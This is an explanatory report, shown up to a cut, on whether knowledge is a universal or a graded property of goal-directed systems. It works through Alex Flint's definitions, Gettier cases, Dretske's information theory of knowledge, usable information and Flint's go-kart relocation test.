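# Is knowledge a fundamental property of goal-directed systems or a matter of degree?

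## The question and its terms

Philosophers who studied knowledge mostly assumed that the knower was a person. Computer scientists and theorists of agency now also apply the word to machines, animals and, in principle, any physical system that steers towards an outcome. Some theorists hold what this report calls the universal view, that anything that reliably achieves goals must have knowledge of its surroundings. Others hold the graded view, that knowledge comes in degrees, that some effective systems have none, and that it is one of several means of success.

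In this report, a goal-directed system is one that tends to bring about a certain range of outcomes from many starting points and despite disturbances. This definition is close to that of an "optimizing system" in the essay *The ground of optimization*, which applies the term to the whole physical process, engine and object together, with no separate mind steering it.

A household thermostat counts as goal-directed. If it is set to 20 degrees on a winter morning, the room ends up near 20 degrees whether it started at 12 or 17, and opening a window for ten minutes makes little difference. A navigator bringing a ship into harbour also counts. She takes bearings on a lighthouse and a headland, marks on her chart where the two lines cross, sees that the current has pushed the ship east, and orders a correction.

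Most people would readily say that a navigator knows where the harbour is, but whether a thermostat knows that the room is cold is disputed. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that even thermostats can have beliefs, and admitted that he said so partly to provoke. The philosopher John Searle, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), called this his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims on behalf of the computer. Neither man's reaction settles much, because someone who finds the idea of a thermostat's beliefs absurd and someone who finds it harmless can agree on every fact about how the device works.

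Alex Flint's *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, poses the problem in a form that makes it harder to rely on such reactions. Suppose someone shows you a closed physical system, points to one region of it, and tells you that knowledge is accumulating there. The problem is to say what this claim means in terms of physics and how you could test it. The opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), gives three versions of the challenge, each barer than the last. The first is a shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. The second is a snapshot of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule about their eight neighbours. The third is a list of numbers that changes from one time step to the next, and the claim is that knowledge is accumulating in some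 subset of them. The tester is not told how the supposed knowledge is encoded, or where the supposed agent stops and its environment begins.

Flint asked the question because machine learning produces systems whose inner workings their makers understand poorly, and he wanted a way to recognise the ones that might gain a lot of influence. His working hypothesis was that an entity needs knowledge of its environment before it can have power over it. He then asked whether knowledge is "a fundamental aspect of all systems" capable of effective goal-directed action, or "a fuzzy intermediate quantity acquired by some intelligent systems and not others". He warned that the sequence gives no final answer. He tried four definitions and found counterexamples to all of them. Three were based on some correspondence between a region and its surroundings, and one on how finely an entity's actions are tuned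 to its environment.

Two features of this set-up matter for everything later. One is that Flint required a satisfactory definition to be such that any entity exerting goal-directed influence over the future *must* accumulate knowledge according to it. That puts the universal view into the job description. If the graded view is correct, no accurate definition will ever meet the requirement, and a string of failures is what one should expect to see. (It is also what one should expect if the right definition is merely hard to find, so the failures are weak evidence.)

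The other is the scope of "goal-directed". Flint compares a ball rolling down a hill, a computer finding the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess, and a team of people building a house. All three converge on a small set of end states despite disturbances along the way, but he says that only the house-builders do it by accumulating knowledge. On the broad definition above, the ball and the computer are therefore goal-directed systems that gather no knowledge. A defender of the universal view can reply that they are not *effective* goal-directed systems. But the defender then needs a test for effectiveness that does not mention knowledge, since otherwise the universal view is true only by definition.

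Having knowledge is also different from accumulating it, so a device that never learns may still have some. A thermostat doesn't learn, so any knowledge it has is knowledge somebody must have put there. Flint's framework allows for this, because he counts natural selection and culture, as well as an individual creature's thinking, among the processes that accumulate knowledge. He sees no particular need to separate what builds up over many lifetimes from what builds up in one. An engineer's choice of sensor and switch could give a thermostat knowledge in the way that selection gives it to a moth.

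### What "fundamental" and "fuzzy" could mean

Flint's two alternatives sound like opposites, and they are not quite. Part of the trouble is the word "fundamental", which can carry at least three claims about knowledge:

- It is universal: every effective goal-directed system has some.
- It is irreducible: nobody can define it in simpler terms, such as information, cause or reliability.
- It is observer-independent: a system has whatever knowledge it has no matter who describes it, or whether anyone does.

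Flint's question appears to be about universality, because it refers to all systems. His companion question, whether knowledge is real, seems closer to observer-independence. He is very unlikely to have meant irreducibility, because he was looking for a definition in physical terms.

Familiar physical properties show that being universal, being irreducible and being independent of a describer are different things. Every ordinary body has a temperature, but physicists define temperature through energy and entropy, so it is universal among such bodies without being irreducible. Standard physics does not define electric charge through anything simpler, yet neutrinos have none. Every body has a speed, but only relative to a frame of reference, so observers in different frames can correctly report different values. Proving that every goal-directed system has knowledge would therefore not show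 that knowledge is irreducible or that it exists independently of a describer.

The last of these came up immediately in the comments on the post, where Chris Leong argued that a collection of particles represents a piece of knowledge only within some interpretative frame. Flint granted that knowledge exists with respect to a goal, but asked whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe that any intelligent species could decode. His example is good but does not quite establish observer-independence, because whether any intelligent species could decode the artefact depends on the species as well as the artefact. It may only show that many observers would agree.

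"Fuzzy intermediate quantity" also combines several claims. Knowledge might have degrees, as when a navigator with a recent survey knows the channel better than one with an old survey. Its boundary might be vague, so that for some systems there is no fact about whether they have any knowledge. Or it might be intermediate between raw information and successful action. Flint does not say what the quantity is intermediate between, but in the comments he says he wants something both informative and ready for use in action, which fits the last reading. These claims are also distinct. For example, the number of coins in a purse has degrees but a sharp boundary at zero. Nor is vagueness necessarily a problem. McCarthy thought the criteria for ascribing beliefs to machines should remain rather vague even after more work, but he doubted that they would allow radically different, equally good descriptions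 of any system of practical interest.

Knowledge can come in degrees and still be universal, as temperature does, since every ordinary body has one. Somebody could hold that every effective goal-directed system has some knowledge, with a thermostat having very little and a navigator a great deal. A commenter on Flint's post, duck_master, went further and defended the idea that an object's knowledge of the world is simply the information it carries about the world. Asked how knowledge could then ever be absent, duck_master replied that knowledge of a particular fact can be absent, but knowledge as a whole cannot. On this view, knowledge is both universal and graded, but rocks have it too, so having it does not distinguish goal-directed systems from other objects.

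The end of Flint's phrase, "some intelligent systems and not others", contradicts the universal view. The graded view, as defined here, includes the claim that some effective systems have much knowledge, some have little, and some have none. The two views therefore disagree about whether an effective system can have no knowledge, but they can agree that knowledge has degrees.

### Information, belief, model, knowledge

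Much of the argument turns on four words that everyday speech uses almost interchangeably.

*Information*, in the technical sense, is a reduction of uncertainty. McCarthy remarks that to have information we need a space of possibilities. For example, if a room is equally likely to be at any of eight whole-degree temperatures, a sensor that only separates the lower four from the upper four halves the possibilities, giving one bit of information. A sensor that identifies the exact degree halves them three times, giving three bits. *Mutual information* is how much learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The definition doesn't require that anyone read the sensor or that it be connected to anything.

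*Belief* adds content that can be wrong and that helps to explain what the system does. McCarthy writes B(s, p) for "in state s, the machine believes the sentence p". The sentence is in the language of the person describing the machine, and the machine need not contain it in any form. A simple thermostat switches the heat on one degree below the setting, switches it off one degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. The simplest B for this thermostat allows it only three possible beliefs about the room, which are that it is too cold, too hot or OK. McCarthy adds only one goal, that the room should be OK. On this account, the thermostat has no beliefs about the weather, whether the heat is on, or its own beliefs.

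On McCarthy's account, a good B should make the machine's beliefs reasonably consistent, have them change sensibly as observations come in, and make its behaviour somewhat rational given its goals. It should also be economical, which is how he avoids ascribing beliefs to stones that never do anything. He concedes that nobody needs this to understand a thermostat, but he sees a modest benefit. When the upstairs of his house grew too hot, he could ask whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Both hypotheses were sensible but wrong. A valve had stuck, so the system could not shut off the hot water, and McCarthy saw no reason to say that the system knew this.

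A *model* is a structure that its user can work with in place of the thing it stands for. The navigator, for example, can draw a line on her chart, find that it crosses a reef, and reject that course before any ship has sailed it. Flint draws a related contrast in a reply to duck_master: someone who carves the moon's position into a piece of wood every night has a simple representation of its path, but the wood does not contain actionable knowledge in the way that a textbook of Newtonian mechanics does. This is plausibly because the carving covers little beyond those nights, while the textbook lets a reader work out the motion of bodies that nobody has yet observed. The three-state thermostat has McCarthy-style beliefs but no model in this sense, because it cannot work out what would happen if it left the heat on for another hour.

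*Knowledge* is the contested term. To know that a reef lies to the north, the navigator must at least believe it, and the belief must be true by more than luck. Philosophers have been trying for more than sixty years to say what distinguishes knowledge from a belief that is true by luck.

### Justified true belief

Discussions of knowledge usually start from the definition that a subject S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes that P, and S is justified in believing that P. Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) showed that these three conditions are not enough. Gettier relied on two assumptions that few people want to give up. The first is that a justified belief can be false. The second is that someone who correctly deduces a conclusion from a justified belief, and accepts it for that reason, is justified in believing the conclusion.

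In one of Gettier's two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he is unaware of both facts. His conclusion is true and he has good grounds for believing it, but he does not know it, because he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket when the coins in his own make it true.

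Many philosophers responded by adding a condition or by strengthening "justified". In *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, Linda Zagzebski (1994) argued that nearly all such repairs must fail, and gave a procedure for constructing counterexamples. It applies to any definition of knowledge as true belief plus some further element X, where X usually leads to the truth but does not guarantee it. There must then be some case of a false belief that fully satisfies X. The procedure starts with such a case and changes a fact that has no bearing on X, so that the belief becomes true. The believer now has a true belief and X, so the definition counts the belief as knowledge even though it is true only by accident.

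In her example, Mary sees a man in her husband's usual chair from fifteen feet away in dim light and believes that her husband is in the living room. Mary's eyesight is good enough for this, and she is almost always right. Tonight the man is her husband's brother, who she has every reason to think is in Australia, so her belief is well-founded but false. If her husband is also in the room, on the other side where she cannot see him, her belief is true.

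The procedure also works against a more careful repair, on which a belief is knowledge only if no further evidence would undermine it. A strong enough version of this condition excludes every false belief, which makes the separate requirement of truth redundant. Against weaker versions, Zagzebski describes a doctor whose patient has all the symptoms of a virus and very high antibody levels against it. The symptoms come from a different, unknown virus, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection, so the diagnosis is false, although the doctor did not base it on any false belief. Zagzebski then supposes that the patient has also caught the first virus, too recently for it to have had any effect, so the diagnosis is true by luck.

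The recipe requires some independence, however small, between X and truth, and Zagzebski lists three ways to escape it. One can insist that justification guarantees truth, which few philosophers have accepted. One can loosen the tie between X and truth so far that knowledge is mostly luck, and accept Gettier's cases as knowledge. Or one can add the absence of luck to the definition, but this doesn't explain how to detect luck in a given case. *게티어 사례와 게티어식 인식적 행운* (2015), a Korean paper on Gettier cases and luck, argues that her recipe is neither necessary nor sufficient for producing them. Even if that is right, Mary and the doctor remain counterexamples to the definitions they were aimed at. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, no analysis has won wide acceptance, and some epistemologists now doubt that knowledge has one, including those who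 treat it as a mental state in its own right. If they are right, knowledge is irreducible, but how many systems have it remains an open question.

Gettier cases matter less to the thermostat than one might expect. Suppose its sensor jams at "too cold" on a day when the room is too cold. The heat comes on and the goal is met, but the reading matches the temperature only by luck. On the first warm afternoon, the thermostat will fail. A goal-directed system has to succeed from many starting points, and a thermostat that does so has a sensor that follows the temperature. Gettier cases show that a generally reliable system can lack knowledge of a particular fact on a particular occasion, as Mary does, but not that a reliable system could lack knowledge altogether.

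The more serious difficulty is S, the subject who knows. Flint ended his sequence with a review of this literature, based mainly on the Stanford article, and found the literature disappointing. The definitions all involve a subject who believes something or has good reason to believe it, and they assume that such subjects exist. He preferred to start from a mechanical universe and ask where in it the knowledge is. He did not claim that his approach was better outright, only that a whole field seemed to have settled on the other one.

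His complaint is a serious one when the question is whether there is a subject at all. Before applying the three-part definition to a thermostat, one must decide whether the thermostat believes anything. If it doesn't, as Searle holds, it knows nothing, whatever its sensor does. If it does, as McCarthy holds, then a working thermostat in a cold room has a true belief from a reliable source, which is all that some accounts of justification require. In both cases, the answer depends almost entirely on the decision about belief and very little on the definition of knowledge.

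McCarthy had already tried another approach, though Flint suspected that nobody had. He began with physical systems and asked when it is right to ascribe mental qualities to them, which he described as the converse of reducing the mental to the physical. But his criteria apply to a machine that somebody has already picked out, with known input lines and a list of states. For instance, he says that a thermostat still knows the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because saying so may help a person repair it. That answer depends on having a concept of a broken temperature control system, as distinct from a certain collection of parts. Someone facing Flint's shipping container would first have to identify such a system inside it.

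## Knowledge as information about the world

If we can't assume that a system contains a subject, a natural approach is to look for a match between a region and its surroundings. Flint tried three accounts of this match. In the simplest, a region accumulates knowledge as it comes to resemble its surroundings more closely. For example, as a survey ship moves along a coast, the ink lines on its chart match the coastline more and more closely. You could check this without first identifying the sailors as subjects, by laying a grid over both chart and coast and testing whether ink in a square of the chart helps predict land in the matching square of coast.

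The test fails if the ship keeps its chart on a computer. The file may describe the coast just as accurately, but it is stored as binary digits in memory cells, and their arrangement looks nothing like a coastline. The file is still related to the coast, since a different coast would have produced a different file. But this relation cannot be seen in a single snapshot, and finding it requires comparing many coasts with the files they produce.

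### Mutual information

Mutual information measures exactly this kind of relation. In Flint's shipping container, you would set up the contents many times with things in different places, let the system run, and record how the region ended up each time. If Y is the state of the surroundings and X is the state of the region, then

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y) is the *entropy* of Y, the average uncertainty about Y in bits. It equals the sum of p(y) log₂(1/p(y)) over Y's possible states. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once you know X.

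Suppose a ship's sextant is in one of eight lockers, all equally likely. The uncertainty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. A slip that reads "locker 5" removes all of it, so the slip carries 3 bits. A smudged slip that could be read as 5 or 6 leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it carries 2 bits. A clear photograph of the sextant in its locker also carries 3 bits about the sextant's location.

Now suppose the slip bears a cryptographic hash of the locker number, a string of gibberish that a fixed public procedure produces from the number. If no two lockers give the same string, the hash also carries 3 bits, so it has the same mutual information as the label and the photograph. But a sailor could use the label at once and the photograph after looking along the row of lockers, and would probably throw the hash away.

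Flint's own counterexample is a rock in orbit. Light reflected from the Earth alters the rock's surface on a subatomic scale, so the rock acquires an enormous amount of information about human affairs. Similarly, inside the container, light that enters the computer's camera also hits its casing. If knowledge were information about the world, the casing would know where everything is about as well as the computer does.

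The rock may carry less information than the example assumes. If we write the locker number as three binary digits and toss a fair coin to decide whether to flip each one, the result carries no information about the locker unless we also know how the coins fell. Heat and stray radiation may scramble the marks on a rock in a similar way, so the rock's score depends on what we assume about everything else that has affected it. I think this is a fair correction to the example, but it doesn't save the definition, because the hash involves no noise and is still useless to the sailor.

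Self-knowledge also poses a difficulty for defining knowledge as mutual information. A computer that examines its own processor under an electron microscope and draws the circuit is surely learning about itself. But the mutual information between any object and itself equals the object's entropy, so by this measure even a rock has complete self-knowledge, and the computer's does not increase as it draws.

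Flint's third definition deals with both problems by ignoring most of the physical detail. A *digital abstraction layer* groups a system's detailed states so that you can predict the system's next group from its current one. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in a vast number of ways, but engineers sort these arrangements into "high" and "low", and anyone who knows the highs and lows throughout a computer can predict its next step. Most groupings don't allow such predictions. In the Game of Life, for instance, knowing whether each row has an odd or even number of live cells is not generally enough to predict whether each row's number will be odd or even at the next step.

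Under this definition, a region's knowledge is the mutual information between the groups in its abstraction layer and the detailed state of the whole system. The rock no longer counts as having knowledge because, as far as anyone can tell, the marks light leaves on it don't form an abstraction layer. The computer with the microscope now gains knowledge, because its memory comes to carry information about its own hardware.

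But a video camera also has a digital memory. If it records everything in front of it, it accumulates more knowledge under this definition than a person who forgets the individual sights but builds a model from them and acts on it. More generally, according to a theorem called the data processing inequality, no computation t on X can increase its information about Y: I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Suppose an astronomer works out the law of a planet's motion from a year of recordings and then erases them. Mutual information can measure what she lost, but not what she gained by finding the law.

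### Dretske's signals

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that recognising anything requires discarding information. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the example of glancing around a well-lit room with 28 people in plain view. Your visual experience contained the information that there were 28, but you didn't count them, so you don't believe that there were 28. To recognise an apple is to extract the fact that it is an apple from an experience that also includes its colour, size and position. In his view, a computer or camera that only passed along the information it received would recognise nothing.

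Dretske wanted to explain knowledge in terms of information without assuming a mind to interpret that information. He needed to define the content of a signal as well as the amount of information it carries, since the average number of bits in a channel does not determine whether a message is about a stroke or a wedding. On his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F when the probability that s is F is 1 given r and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given only what the receiver already knows. The smudged slip does not carry the information that the sextant is in locker 5, but it would for a sailor who already knew that locker 6 was empty.

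Dretske insisted on a probability of exactly 1 for three reasons. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal that gave each of two facts a probability of 0.91 would carry each fact but could fail to carry both together, since the probability of both might be only 0.83. Second, information would be lost along a chain of copies, even though each copy carried the information in the one before. Third, any lower threshold would be arbitrary. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you cannot know from that alone that the ball someone has drawn is red.

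Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused by information, so having the information is not enough. Suppose your friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again. If the pattern convinces you that your friend is at the door, you know it. If any knock would have convinced you, and somebody else might have been at the door, you don't know it, even though you heard the pattern. Likewise, the hash carries the information that the sextant is in locker 5, just as the label does, but a sailor who cannot read the hash and opens locker 5 out of habit has only a lucky belief.

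Because a signal cannot carry false information, Gettier cases do not arise on Dretske's account. He takes the first of Zagzebski's escape routes by making the extra condition guarantee truth. But then hardly any real signal seems good enough, since a gauge's spring could always have broken. Dretske replied that talk of information presupposes stable background conditions, and that we rightly set the chance of a broken spring at zero when we work out what we can learn from a sound gauge. He admitted that deciding what belongs to the background is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic. That seems to me a larger concession than he made it sound, because the decision can determine whether somebody knows.

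The main objection is that a belief can misrepresent the world. Information can't be false, so a belief's content cannot simply be the information it carries. Suppose a child's brain enters the same state when the child sees a bird or an aeroplane. That state carries at most the information that there is a bird or an aeroplane. If that is also the state's content, a child who points at an aeroplane and says "bird" has made no mistake.

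Dretske answers that the content of a state depends on the information it developed to carry during learning. A patch of blue on a map means water because mapmakers use blue for that purpose, and it still means water where a careless mapmaker has coloured dry land blue. Similarly, a teacher shows a child birds and corrects the child's errors until some internal structure responds to birds. When an aeroplane later triggers that structure, the structure falsely represents the aeroplane as a bird.

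I don't think this quite works, and one of Dretske's own examples shows why. Every sample of water that a child sees also contains oxygen, so Dretske needs a reason to say that the child has learned the concept *water* rather than *oxygen*. He says that we can test the child with rust or air, which also contain oxygen, and find no response. But a child who has just learned "bird" does respond to aeroplanes, so the same test suggests that this child's concept was *bird or aeroplane* all along. To avoid that conclusion, Dretske has to appeal to the purpose of the lesson, which is not part of the statistical relation between the brain and birds. If so, information alone is not enough for belief, which his account of knowledge requires.

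### Information for whom?

Someone who defines knowledge as mutual information can instead accept all the counterexamples. The commenter duck_master did so in response to Flint's opening post, but added that knowledge is relative to the level of description. On this view, the rock as a quantum object knows about human affairs, while the rock as an everyday object, with its larger cracks and rough chemistry, knows something about how it formed but nothing about us.

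This is consistent, and it explains why the claim about the rock sounds odd, since we normally think of rocks at the everyday level. But duck_master supports the claim by saying what *he or she* would know after examining the rock for a very long time. An examiner with superb instruments could learn from the rock without the rock knowing anything. The view also credits the camera with more knowledge than the astronomer. Flint's requirement that knowledge be ready for action avoids this result, although he granted that it might stretch the ordinary meaning of "knowledge".

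duck_master also supplied an example that is awkward for the mutual-information view. He or she did not know what 384,384 × 20,201 was until a calculator gave 7,764,941,184. The product could never have been anything else, so its entropy is zero, and the calculator's display carried zero bits about it. Something improved all the same, and only computation can account for it.

Another commenter, Chloe Thompson, proposed measuring how much a record shortens the description of a fact. Her measure was K(x) − K(x|r), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, and K(x|r) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given the record r. She soon saw that it measured the wrong thing, because a very short program, such as one that tries every input until one matches a given hash, may take an impossibly long time to run.

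Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the reader's limits into the definition. They start with a set V of rules that a reader is able to use, each of which turns an observation into a probability for every possible answer. The uncertainty that remains is then the average surprise under the best rule in the set:

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest value, over all f in V, of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

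Usable information is the amount by which observing X improves predictions of Y: I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X). If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only rules that a person or computer could feasibly apply, an encrypted message may carry almost no usable information about the enemy's plans, and decrypting it produces a great deal. Under this restriction, the astronomer's work also increases usable information.

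Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, but *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. They don't disagree about any fact. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information and doesn't carry over to usable information.

Unlike Dretske's information, the new measure also allows an observation to mislead. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single cases, which is negative when a reader would have done better to ignore the observation. Suppose that locker labels are right 99 times in 100, and that a sailor trusts them to exactly that degree. On average, a label gives her 2.89 bits. When a label is wrong, she assigns the true locker a probability of about 0.0014, whereas blind guessing would have given it 0.125, so the label gives her about −6.5 bits.

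With only eight lockers, usable information separates the hash from the label less than one might expect. Anyone who can compute the hash can apply it to the numbers 1 to 8, write the results in a table, and look up the string on the slip. If V includes that table, the hash gives 3 usable bits, as many as the label. The definition uses the best rule in V whether or not the reader has found it, so the hash counts as giving 3 usable bits even to a sailor who could have made the table but never thought of doing so.

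We can choose a V that allows reading numerals and excludes the table. The hash then scores zero, but only because we have written the difference between the two slips into V by hand. Excluding a rule is better justified when, as in cryptography, there are too many possibilities to try. If the hidden item is a random string of 128 binary digits, the table needs about 3.4 × 10³⁸ rows, so no feasible V contains it. duck_master's case of a computer that stores only hashes of everything it observes is more like this one, as long as the observations are too rich to guess.

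A newer measure also counts the length of the rule. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) considers programs that run within a time limit and selects the one with the smallest sum of its own length and the average surprise that remains. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program for reading labels is 30 bits longer than one that guesses at random, and a program for decoding hashes is 3,000 bits longer. If guessing leaves 3 bits of surprise per search and the other programs leave none, the label-reader makes up for its extra length after 10 searches and the hash-decoder after 1,000.

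This separates the slips and fits the idea that the sailor lacks a decoder rather than brainpower. But program length depends on the programming language, and a language with the hash table built in would reverse the order. Finzi and colleagues note that when programs have no time limit, the choice of language changes the length of the shortest one by at most a fixed amount. That amount matters little for large bodies of data, but in a problem with eight lockers it could easily account for the whole difference.

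### The artefact and the rock

These measures help distinguish Flint's alien artefact from an ordinary rock. The artefact might open with simple pictures, use them to explain a notation, and then use the notation to set out a theory. It would then supply much of its own decoder. A rock might contain enough traces of its history for some vast intelligence to infer the same theory, but that reader would have to supply nearly all of the decoder. Usable information about the theory is therefore available from the artefact for a wide range of V, and from the rock for hardly any. This difference is objective, even though it concerns how the two objects relate to possible readers.

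Flint went on to ask, in the same exchange, what a statement of the laws of physics has that gives its recipient power and that a random string lacks, given that a random string is as hard to compress as anything can be. A distinction drawn by Finzi and colleagues may be part of the answer. They separate *epiplexity*, the length of the best program that a reader with limited time can find for some data, from the randomness left over. A random string is nearly all randomness and has almost no epiplexity. The same is true of the output of a good pseudorandom generator for any reader without the key, even though a short program produces it.

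Learnable structure cannot be the whole answer, because a carefully invented history of a battle could have as much of it as an accurate one. The epiplexity paper states explicitly that the measure takes no account of whether the structure is relevant to a particular task. We still need a connection between the book and the battle to distinguish the true history.

### Why information is still necessary

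Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing partly inspired Flint's sequence, argued in 2008 that every system needs such a connection. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, you have to observe something to form accurate beliefs about it. The argument uses Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that operates a tiny door between two chambers of gas. If it lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, one chamber heats up and the other cools, and an engine could run on the difference. The second law of thermodynamics forbids this unless entropy rises elsewhere to compensate. A demon that knew the molecules' speeds without interacting with them could avoid that increase, and could turn warm water into electricity and ice cubes. Yudkowsky concludes that one thing cannot gain information about another without interacting with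 it and doing physical work.

Some philosophers of physics deny that information and thermodynamics have any such deep connection, and suspect that people have read too much into the similarity between the two formulas for entropy. The conclusion that matters here does not depend on the physics. Xu and colleagues prove that if X is statistically independent of Y, the usable information from X to Y is zero for every permitted V, however powerful the reader. A system whose internal state is independent of the sextant's location may open the right locker one time in eight, but that state cannot improve its chances.

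The requirement applies only to facts that could have been otherwise, so it doesn't cover duck_master's multiplication. The system also doesn't have to make its own observations. A navigator can rely on a chart that someone else surveyed, as long as it was copied reliably at each step. The rock in orbit more than meets the requirement, and so does the hash held by a sailor who cannot read it.

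## Knowledge as what makes action effective

A sailor who cannot read the hash opens the same lockers she would without it, and the rock in orbit moves as it would if light had never marked its surface. Because neither piece of information changes what anything does, Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, tried to define knowledge by its effect on action. This was his fourth definition, and he said effective action was the informal standard by which he had judged the other three.

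His first example is a computer that has to send a message to a satellite whose position it doesn't know, with only enough power to transmit once. It scans the sky, combines many noisy observations into an estimate of the position, and then transmits. When it starts scanning, its prospects are about equally good wherever the satellite is, because it still has time to find it. With made-up figures, suppose its chance of success is 0.8 for every position. Just before it transmits, it has aimed at one patch of sky, so its chance is perhaps 0.99 if the satellite is there and almost zero if it is anywhere else.

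As the computer gains knowledge, its expected performance depends more on how the world is. Flint found this counter-intuitive, because we usually think of knowledge as making us more flexible. He imagines growing up in a community that bans all technology, moving into the modern world, and struggling to find food and housing until a stranger explains how to use a search engine. The newcomer now copes much better in the world as it is, but worse in any world where search engines exist and give false answers. Search engines are wrong in far more possible worlds than they are right, so the newcomer has gained by relying on a very rare arrangement that happens to be the actual one.

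Sensitivity alone can't be enough for knowledge. A computer that has locked onto the wrong patch of sky depends on the satellite's position for its success just as much as one that has locked onto the right patch, so a measure of sensitivity gives both the same score. Flint says that if we have designed the tracker well, the position it relies on will match the true one, but the definition has to require that match.

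### The relocation test

Flint turned the idea into a test using computer-driven go-karts on a walled course. One kart uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next turn and plans its steering accordingly. Just as it enters a right-hand turn, we freeze the world, replace the turn with a left-hand one, and let the kart continue. It needs a few observations to detect the change, and by then it has begun to steer right. We compare this with how the kart takes the same left-hand turn when it approaches normally. Suppose, for illustration, that on a scale from 0 to 1 it scores 0.9 normally and 0.4 after the swap. The difference of 0.5 measures the knowledge it had accumulated about the right-hand turn.

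A simpler kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall, corrects its course slightly, and carries on. It might score 0.6 on the left-hand turn whether or not there was a right-hand turn in the same place a moment earlier, because it does the same thing in both cases. By this test, it has accumulated no knowledge. Adding sensors and a hard drive that stores everything they pick up would not change this result. Like the recording camera, the kart would hold a great deal of information, more than the kart that plans, but it would still score 0.6 in both conditions because it never consults its recordings.

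In general, you can measure a system's knowledge by moving it suddenly into a different environment and comparing its performance there with that of the same system placed there from the start. You repeat this for many environments similar to the original. The system had knowledge to the extent that it does systematically worse when moved suddenly.

One problem is that the result depends on how slowly a system replaces its knowledge. An expert driver might see the new turn at a glance and take it as well as if she had been approaching it all along. She scores 0.9 both times, so the test detects no knowledge, although she knew that the first turn went to the right. Flint came close to this case when he said that the test would work even on a kart designed for courses that change shape, as long as the kart was acting on a model that takes time to accumulate. The expert's picture of the turn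 takes almost no time to form. Similarly, if two karts have identical models of the course but one updates its model ten times as fast, that kart loses less from the swap and gets credit for less knowledge.

A defender of the test could reply that the expert learned very little about this particular turn. But the test also misses what she learned over years about turns in general, such as how well tyres grip and where to brake, because left-hand turns obey the same physics as right-hand ones and this knowledge is just as useful after the swap. You could detect it by replacing the tarmac with ice, since a driver who had practised on tarmac would do worse there than if she had practised on ice. Each swap reveals knowledge only of the features it changes, and the phrase "similar environments" doesn't specify which features to change.

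Testing on ice would still reveal nothing about the kart that bumps into walls. Its rule suits a course with solid walls, and a designer would have chosen a different rule for a cliff road. But the kart never learns, so it does as badly on a cliff road after a year as after a second. To count the designer's knowledge, "from the start" would have to mean from before anyone built the kart. The same is true of any knowledge that natural selection has put into a moth. The test therefore misses any knowledge that a system did not gather for itself.

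The test can also find knowledge where there seems to be none. A new boot gradually takes the shape of its owner's foot, and then fits somebody else worse than if that person had worn it from new. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) points out that a system can be sensitive to disturbances without regulating anything. Applying the test only to goal-directed systems would exclude the boot, but not a kart that picks up a nail on one course and then does worse on every other course than if it had been driven there from the start. Requiring the system to do well where it already is would exclude the kart, as well as the computer that has locked onto the wrong patch of sky.

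### The sunken map

Flint gave up the definition because of a different case, in which a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coast but the ship sinks before anyone has used or copied the map. No action ever depends on the map, so there is no performance to compare. Yet anyone who had gone aboard could have watched the crew making an accurate map, and Flint thought it would be strange to deny that this was knowledge merely because nobody used it later.

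Charlie Steiner replied in the comments that we call the map knowledge because we expect maps to have readers, even before we have seen anyone use that particular one. Steiner added that you could try to predict from a map's atoms alone whether it is readable, but you would sometimes get odd results unless you also modelled the surroundings to see who might read it.

This seems to explain why the map strikes us differently from the rock, and it also suggests how to repair the test. In the test, we already consider what would happen if a turn changed direction, so we could also consider what would happen if the ship had stayed afloat and the captain had ordered a return along the coast by night. If we then swapped the coast for another, a crew who trusted their map might run aground, while a crew without a map would have kept well out to sea.

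But under the same repair, the data recorder again counts as containing knowledge. A commenter on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* argued that either both the recorder and the map contain knowledge or neither does, since we could retrieve the kart's hard drive and find accurate recordings, just as we could board the ship and find an accurate map. The map still takes less work to use. A helmsman can steer by it almost at once, whereas a driver would first have to calculate the shape of the course from the sensor readings.

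Another comment there proposes a definition that includes the map's reader. For a given navigator, knowledge of the coast accumulates in a parchment to the extent that she can make her steering depend on the coast by looking only at the parchment. Suppose she would reach a village on time under a much wider range of conditions with the map than without it, and that seeing the coast itself would help her a great deal if she didn't have the map but very little if she did. Then the map substitutes for sight of the coast. A map that is not on board still counts if some small change, such as bringing it aboard, would let her use it this way. The comment also raises a difficulty with this definition. A navigator on the other side of the world has no use for the map, and making her use it would require changing her goal, which is not a small change.

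### The value of information

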